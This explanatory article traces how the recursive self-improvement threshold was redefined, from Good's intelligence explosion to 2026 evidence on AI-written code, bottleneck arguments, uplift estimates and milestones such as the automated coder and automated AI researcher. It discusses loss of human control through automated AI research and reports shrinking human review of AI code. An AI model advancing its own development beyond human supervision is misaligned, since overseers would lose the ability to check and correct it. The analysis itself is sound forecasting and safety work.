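# From AI-Written Code to Automated AI Research: How the Self-Improvement Threshold Was Redefined

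## What was the worry about AI that writes its own code?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In the full sense of the term, the systems choose what to try, do the work and judge the results without human direction. For decades, this process has been the standard account of how people could lose control of AI. If each generation is more capable than the last and arrives more quickly, the people nominally in charge have less and less time to check each system before a stronger one replaces it. A popular version of the warning reduced this to one sign, the day when AI starts writing the code for the next AI.

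### The original argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

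The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing argument for why the improvement would continue past the first step. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from a machine that people have designed and that is more intelligent than any of them. It is therefore better at designing machines, and can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and Chalmers granted that a critic might deny this. He also allowed that a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention could each keep capable machines from building anything, and he called these defeaters.

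Good's trigger was a machine better than people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky judged Good's condition sufficient but "far more than necessary", since an AI could be very good at computer science and still be poor at manipulating people. His own version used skill at building AIs as the trigger, and he gave a range for how much would be enough. The upper end was an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working faster and along more lines at once than any earlier designer. He reasoned that if such an AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. The lower end was an improved optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. His median guess fell in between, and he admitted that it was based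 mostly on ignorance.

The compiler, at the lower end, is software that produces software. Programmers have had compilers for decades, and running one on itself repeatedly does not lead to continuing improvement. Yudkowsky thought that an AI somewhat less clever than human computer scientists might start the process by trying far more changes than they could and using each gain in the next search. Natural selection, after all, produced human intelligence without foresight. But he also allowed that a weak AI might be no better at improving AIs than mice would be at improving mice. People would then have to keep making the improvements until the AI could compete with them at computer science.

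Whatever the trigger, the explosion also depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With k below 1, the reaction dies away. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, one pessimistic assumption is that gains grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. On that assumption, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of about 6.908. Adding that gain to the work raises the next round's yield only to about 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky called this outcome a fizzle. He expected much better returns, but he treated the question as open and did not claim that AI must behave like uranium. He also thought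 that whether a fast takeoff would be bad depended on the AI's goals.

### How code came to stand for the whole

Neither Good nor Yudkowsky, then, treated writing code as the trigger. That shorthand came from popular discussion. In an April podcast episode, *Max Tegmark*, Fridman (2023) interviewed the MIT physicist, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. Tegmark said that safety researchers had warned for years against teaching AI to write code, because it was the first step, though only the first, towards recursive self-improvement, and that the industry had done so anyway.

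In a story in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, an AI that rewrites its own software sets off an intelligence explosion almost immediately. Its one task is "programming AI Systems". It starts out worse than people at this, but redesigns its own software four times within five hours and becomes superhuman at it, according to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*. Present systems depend heavily on vast amounts of hardware and large datasets, but the fictional AI manages without them, as Hanson remarked.

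In the 2000s Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI", a modest program that could read its own source code and write improved versions of itself, according to an article by two University of Galway computer scientists that Stuff republished from The Conversation in 2026. If an AI is simply a program, improving the program improves the AI, which helps explain why the shorthand of AI writing its own code once seemed so natural. But a language model's abilities lie in billions of numerical parameters that training sets, and the code that people write mostly governs that training. If an AI edits the code, somebody still has to train a new model. The two computer scientists therefore described the present form of self-improvement as slow, with cycles of months or years, because each cycle has to wait for human approval and a long period of training.

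Well before AI commonly wrote code, some writers treated code as one of several things a self-improving AI could improve. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* (2018) distinguishes improvement in hardware, learning, code and goals. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path: AI first speeds up programming, then handles pieces of research on its own, and eventually runs whole research cycles. One thought coding ability was already close to machine learning (ML) research ability, saying that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D". The interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited some through papers on this very topic, so the sample was not random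 and the share who agreed is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Still, people close to the work evidently saw coding as the first step, and how far AI can go beyond it depends on what else goes into building a model.

### How a company builds a frontier model

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means choosing which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

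Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Somebody has to pick this idea over dozens of others. Then an engineer, or now an AI system, writes the code that assembles the data and trains a small model on it, and the trial occupies a set of chips for hours or days. Next the team compares the small model with an otherwise identical one and judges whether the difference is real or luck, and whether it would hold in a model hundreds of times larger. If the team thinks it would, the company uses the change in the final training run, which produces the full-scale model. That run takes weeks or months on a huge number of chips, and no company can afford to repeat it often.

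Experiment compute is the computing power available for trials, as distinct from the final run. It is scarce because trials compete for chips with the final run and with paying customers. Researchers raised the choice between serving customers and doing research in ten of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted. Fast coding only partly relieves this shortage. A programmer who finishes a day's work in a minute still has to wait for the trial, although more efficient code can fit more trials on the same chips. Anthropic writes that carrying out the work now takes almost no human time, "even if it still has costs in compute".

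The other scarce thing is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and judging the results. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week; the agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Someone still has to notice when an excellent score on a small test is misleading.

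Anthropic describes Claude's abilities by how much direction it needs, rather than by whether the work is engineering or research. It compares Claude's progress with a career. A junior employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can often handle the middle kind of work, and in research it matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic says Claude falls well short at choosing goals, in engineering as much as in research. This is a company's assessment of its own product, though on this last point it is reporting a weakness.

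### Better methods and more computing

Models also improve for reasons unrelated to skill at AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), separates three sources of growth. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware by about 2.5. The third source is algorithmic progress, which is researchers finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. It reduces the computing needed by a factor of about three a year, or perhaps six on some newer estimates. At a factor of three, a training job that needs 900 chips today would need 300 next year and 100 the year after.

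Since the factors multiply, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 gives growth of about 11 times a year in what the field calls effective compute. The report rounds this down to ten and warns that every component is uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, algorithmic progress accounts for about 45% of the yearly growth at the threefold estimate and about 58% at the sixfold one. So roughly half of the growth comes from something that AI researchers, human or artificial, can speed up by thinking better. The other half comes from chip production and investment, which an AI that writes good training code does not directly increase. Algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers need them to run experiments.

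The loop that worried Good involves these same quantities. Genewein and colleagues explain that if AI speeds up research, the resulting progress lets a company run AI systems that are faster, more numerous and possibly more capable, which speed up research further. Exponential growth has a constant rate, but here the rate would rise as the systems improved, and in theory such growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems hit limits long before that, so growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. The report acknowledges that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

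People disagree about how much judgment the loop needs. Anthropic argues that paradigm-changing ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could drive a great deal of progress without much judgment. The DeepMind report attributes most algorithmic gains to many small changes that add up, which lends this view some support. But someone still had to choose which small changes to try, and Anthropic concedes that more computing and data might not be able to produce the judgment of a great researcher.

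By 2026 AI systems largely wrote their own code, at least at some leading companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. But Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement, which it takes to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, had not arrived. ABC News found that the leading companies defined the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI into the next model, while others require full autonomy. The milestones under discussion had become a superhuman coder, an automated AI researcher, or a measured doubling in the pace of AI progress. Perhaps code was only ever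 a rough stand-in for the ability that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, or perhaps people found reasons to discount the warning sign once it had appeared.

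## If AI writes most of the code, why has progress not exploded?

### What the companies count

AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic's tracking system attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines added to the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those also count scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure cautious because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall,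 according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Outside estimates are lower, though they cover other people's code. In a survey by the company Sonar, technology professionals guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Its researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written functions and ran it on over 30 million changes by 160,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. It reports traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before anyone merges them, by the end of the period studied.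 The method found no traces in early 2024, so false alarms are probably rare, but it misses AI use that leaves no trace. It also covers only public code, so the 17% doesn't contradict what Anthropic reports about its own codebase.

All these shares measure how much of the code's text AI wrote. If an engineer spends a morning working out why training is slow and then asks Claude for a 200-line fix, all 200 lines count as Claude's. The shares also don't measure volume, so a company could go from 0% to 80% while producing no more code than before. Anthropic separately reports that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

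Pichai has since said that the share of AI-written code is no longer a meaningful measure, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, its newest AI for coding, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. A share approaching 100% can't rise much further, whatever happens to productivity, which is an innocent reason to drop the measure, though doing so could also be seen as moving the goalposts.

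### The bottleneck argument

The usual explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose a research project takes ten hours. Coding takes five, and the other five go to choosing the experiment, waiting for chips, interpreting the results, and checking other people's work. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, it takes 15 minutes, but the other work still takes five hours. The project then takes 5.25 hours instead of ten, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, and the speedup would be exactly 2.

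If coding makes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), which can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s is. With p at 50%, replacing an AI that codes 20 times faster with one that codes 1,000 times faster raises the speedup from 1.90 to just under 2. If coding were 80% of the work, the ceiling would be 5, and at 90% it would be 10. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research is coding, which nobody knows precisely.

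The law also explains why a gain of this kind need not lead to further gains. Yudkowsky's reactor kept going because each neutron produced slightly more than one new neutron. In the ten-hour project, once AI has made coding 20 times faster, coding takes up only about 5% of the project's new total time, so a model that codes even better could save at most that 5%.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers push more code, and that employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He thought verification was the real gap on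 the way to autonomous systems. If an AI cannot tell whether what it has built is any good, self-improvement may stop after the first round.

### Does the ceiling hold?

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. A researcher who once thought for a week about which of ten designs to build can now have AI build all ten and see which one works, so extra code replaces some of the thinking. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra thinking, which is the case Amdahl's law describes. At one, a common middle assumption, each kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If half the time goes to coding and coding becomes 20 times faster, output then rises by the square root of 20, or about 4.5 times, instead of the 1.9 times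 that Amdahl's law gives.

But building all ten designs uses about ten times as much scarce experiment compute as building one, so people can replace thinking with code only as far as their compute allows.

A different reply accepts the arithmetic but defines the milestone so that no slow step remains. Critics of fast-takeoff forecasts might imagine that AI has mastered 190 of the 200 activities in AI research. If the other ten make up 1% of the work, progress can go at most 100 times faster. But AI 2027, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, sets a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, which must outperform the best human researchers at all of AI research. An AI that is bad at ten essential activities doesn't qualify, however good it is at the rest. Once an AI qualifies, no step has to wait for a person, so any limit on speed must come from something else, such as the supply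 of chips.

This definition answers the objection, but it has drawbacks. A milestone that depends on AI's weakest skill is harder to reach, so the disagreement is now about how long AI will take to get there from writing most of the code. The new milestone also gives less warning than the old one did, because AI reaches it only after mastering every easier skill.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

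If Amdahl's law held strictly at Anthropic, its engineers would have little reason to produce 8 times as much code, because the rest of their work could not keep up. In mid-2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used this reasoning to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Kwa presented the result as his own opinion, said that others at METR disagreed, and noted that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

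He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He also assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI does nothing to speed up the other half of the job, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. With the elasticity at one, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Code output grew to 8 times its previous level and everything else stayed the same, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

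The elasticity of one is a guess, but it turns out to matter surprisingly little. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will move their time out of coding once it becomes cheap. They will then produce 8 times the code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, and all the time they save goes into the rest of the job. If code is a good replacement, they will move their time into coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce 8 times as much. The uplift comes out close to 2.8 either way, as Kwa's figures show:

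| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of zero, the model has no solution. Even if researchers saved all their coding time, they could at most double their other work, which would need only twice as much code. Kwa also found the first row of the table implausible because he doubted that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. He concluded that code and other work are not strong complements at Anthropic, so the strict form of the bottleneck argument fails.

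AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate of the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers working with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central guess for the uplift was about 2.5.

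His colleague Nate Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argued, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Some readers objected that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which may earn money without advancing research. Kwa had also assumed that researchers use their time sensibly, and inferred that code must be a decent replacement for other work. Others thought one could just as well assume that code is a poor replacement and infer that people are writing a lot of code they don't need, perhaps because writing it has become fun or because managers can count it.

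Kwa makes a good case that wordiness can't account for most of the recent rise in code per person at Anthropic. Output was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, but newer models did not seem much wordier than the previous ones. The argument is weaker against the objection that much of the added code has little value, since people write more low-value code as coding gets easier. One reader proposed having AI delete every line it could from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do, which would at least settle the wordiness question.

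Even the full 2.83 would not mean that AI progress runs 2.83 times faster, because research also depends on computing. Kwa got a speedup of 1.77 times using one proposed weighting of labor and computing.

### What people measured

Controlled trials would avoid most of these assumptions, and METR has run two. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%. The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with early 2025 tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result matters more, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

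METR (2026) started the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out zero effect. METR has little confidence in these estimates. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers did not want to do half their work without AI at the rate offered. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved.

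METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected the difference. For example, AI lets a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly have needed one. Even the lower figures could be inflated. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the first trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven people claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more questions, and in the two cases where METR could look at the published work, it was confident that they were exaggerating. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times the output with AI, and the company expects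 that the true figure was somewhat lower.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that developers who adopted AI tools increased their code output far more than their releases of finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they took up successive kinds of AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, to avoid a comparison with people who might be using AI privately. After adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes (commits), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Across four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of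 them.

AI's effect looks largest when measured in lines of code, which is another reason to discount Anthropic's figure of 8. Demirer and colleagues calculated that the pattern they found fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that must follow, well below the 0.5 that Kwa considered the lowest plausible value. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would require AI to have made coding about 270 times faster, which nobody believes. The two results measure somewhat different things, since Demirer and colleagues looked at the steps from code to release and Kwa looked at how researchers divide their day. An AI company also doesn't need strangers to discover and download its experimental code, so it avoids one bottleneck that app developers face. But if research resembles ordinary software development at all closely, the likelier explanation of the 8 is that much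 of the extra code is of little use.

Individual companies can do better than the average developer on GitHub, at least under good conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 produced before the announcement.

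Part of the rise may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This lowered their main estimate to 1.46 times. Developers gained about 12% when they started and more as they kept using the tools. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case and their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

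A company where AI wrote nearly all the code got perhaps 1.5 times as much output from each developer. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold, but that figure doesn't account for other causes. Amdahl's law would predict gains of this size if coding were between a third and somewhat more than half of the job. These gains are good evidence that the old warning sign, taken literally, was a poor guide to how fast progress would be.

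The company's bottleneck was code review. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by having AI do the reviewing. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. People reviewed 68%, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they could not see slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

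Der Spiegel's article described Anthropic's developers checking AI code line by line. In the company that He and colleagues studied, people had largely stopped doing that. *Comprehension Audits* found a milder version of this in AI developers' public code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request. A company can therefore ease the bottleneck by letting people check less, even if AI has not become any better at judging its own work.

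## What exactly are the superhuman coder and the automated AI researcher?

The share of code that AI writes does not show whether AI could do the engineers' job without them. To set a milestone that would matter for the pace of progress, AI 2027 describes whole jobs that AI might take over, first the engineer's and then the researcher's. OpenAI has since used similar names for systems that could fall well short of those descriptions.

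### The superhuman coder

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research paper published with AI 2027, divides AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, choosing between them and working out what the results imply. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can check code more easily than a judgment about what to study.

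A superhuman coder has to master only implementation. The company must be able to run, "with 5% of their compute budget", 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must finish AI research coding tasks, on average, in a thirtieth of the time the company's best coder would take, including any time spent on dead ends. The agents must also cover the specialties of the company's other top coders.

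Suppose a company has 100 research engineers. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion paper, bases the number of agents on the number of engineers rather than all researchers, so this company would need 3,000 agents running on 5% of its computing power. Each would do in a day what takes the company's best engineer a month. Together they could do the work of 90,000 such engineers, or 900 for each engineer on staff. By comparison, Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much code as before. The limit on computing also matters, because an AI that needed most of the company's chips to write code would leave few for experiments.

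No single test covers all this. Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that both people and AI systems have attempted, and imagined an AI that outscored about 95% of the human attempts. They then listed what it would still lack, with each step including all the earlier ones:

- It would have to complete projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests.
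- It would have to do so in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines.
- It would have to manage without the tests, from a vague description of the goal.
- It would have to handle several projects that depend on one another.
- It would have to do the actual projects of a frontier AI company.
- It would have to reach the required speed and cost.

They also allowed time for gaps they had not thought of. An AI that had passed every step but the last could already do an engineer's job at an engineer's speed and price, but it would not yet be a superhuman coder. An AI that writes most of a company's code while people set the tasks and approve the results could be stuck on one of the early steps.

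Even a superhuman coder would probably leave people in charge of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined elite scientists directing large teams of agents. They guessed that coding would be about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and discuss.

### From coder to researcher

The next milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments. The factors of 30 for speed and number still apply.

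Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack skills that better training exercises could teach. For example, a model might practice predicting an experiment's result before the experiment runs, or a model whose training data stopped six months ago might try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They gave the remaining 30% to a gap that only new science could close. It is much harder to grade whether a piece of research contributes to its field than to check whether a program passes its tests, so a training method that depends on clear grades might not carry over to research.

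A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" by the gap between a company's best researcher and its median one. On a logarithmic scale, the AI must be twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. If the best were worth ten median researchers, the AI would be worth 100 of the best. Artificial superintelligence extends a similar comparison to every cognitive task, using the best and median professionals in a whole field instead of one company. These two definitions are useful for building a forecast, but they are hard to check against a real system because there is no agreed scale for research skill.

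### The automated coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its headline milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) centers on the automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. A company with 500 engineers would have an automated coder if it could remove all of them, leave the coding to AI using up to 5% of its computing, and still move as fast as it would with the 500 engineers and no AI.

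This AI does not have to be faster than a person, outnumber the staff 30 to one or match the best engineer. It can be mediocre at some tasks if it makes up for that on others, as long as no essential task stops the project. Engineers might still be worth employing, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, and a company that used both could move faster than either. So the new definition lowered the bar, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people trying to delay an alarm. However, the same model also pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by several years.

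The group also loosened its definition of the superhuman AI researcher, dropping the factors of 30. The AI must now match the research taste a company would have if every researcher were as skilled as its best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing for this, less than for coding because people currently put more labor into coding than into choosing experiments. It must also qualify as an automated coder. The superintelligent AI researcher is now defined in standard deviations, a measure of how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it.

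The new model also added a milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI, which comes before artificial superintelligence. This AI must be at least as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. A reader of a later update by the AI Futures Project complained that "virtually" made such a definition useless, like forecasting when spaceships will go almost as fast as light. Artificial superintelligence would do those remote jobs far better than the best people.

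By April 2026 the group was describing the automated coder more simply, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another reader objected that no company ever faces this choice. Near the threshold, either option could put the company out of business, so imagining the choice would not settle a dispute. There is also a wide range of cases between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already dismissed them because they were no longer worth their pay. A member of the team acknowledged the weaknesses, asked for a better idea and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Someone else suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. A company could look up both figures, but the comparison would show how much it values AI, not whether the work could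 continue without engineers.

The group forecasts when the automated coder will arrive using METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs at 80% success was one year, and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference to how reliable the AI must be and how to count work that many people do in parallel. A system that 125 engineers build in a year could count as a one-year task or a 125-year task.

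METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes this dependence on time horizons. Changing the assumption about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle this question and that direct estimates of uplift would narrow the range. Kokotajlo had already written that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift if anyone had the data. The METR model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it has no separate coder stage before its endpoint of 99% automation of AI research.

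### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has two milestones of its own, with target dates of September 2026 and March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, in practice people decide what needs doing and several agents work on limited pieces of it at once. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate, speed or cost.

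The March 2028 goal, the automated AI researcher, is harder to define. In *OpenAI's Plan*, Harvey (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* describes a system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. In the same article, Pachocki said he would not let existing tools "take the reins and design the whole thing". But in September 2026 OpenAI described an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

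A system can work autonomously and still be supervised, as a doctoral student is while running a project alone for months. But OpenAI has not said how often human supervisors would step in, which determines how much people would still control. These descriptions also don't require the system to match even an average human researcher. OpenAI could therefore announce an automated AI researcher that finishes some large projects by itself, even if the company still needed its engineers for everything else. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, OpenAI would then not even have an automated coder.

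A fully automated laboratory, in which no human sets the direction, would go beyond all these milestones. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In a fully automated laboratory, AI would make all these decisions. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. An automated AI researcher under supervision would rate about a 4, while a fully automated laboratory would need a 5 on every task that still mattered, including the choice of what to work on. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings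 are subjective and that AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues.

| Milestone | Who defined it, and when | What it must do | What people still do | How one would tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI; goal announced in 2025, definition restated in 2026 | Carry out well-defined research tasks, some worth a few days of a researcher's time | Choose the tasks, steer the work, judge the results | OpenAI's own measurements; the definition has no pass mark |
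| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Replace the whole coding staff, using 5% of the company's computing | Choose experiments and interpret results | The project runs as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland and Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | Code 30 times faster than the best engineer, with 30 agents per engineer, on 5% of the computing | Choose experiments and interpret results | It passes every step beyond RE-Bench, including speed and cost |
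| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Carry out large research projects itself | Supervise, set priorities, decide what to scale up or release | No stated pass mark |
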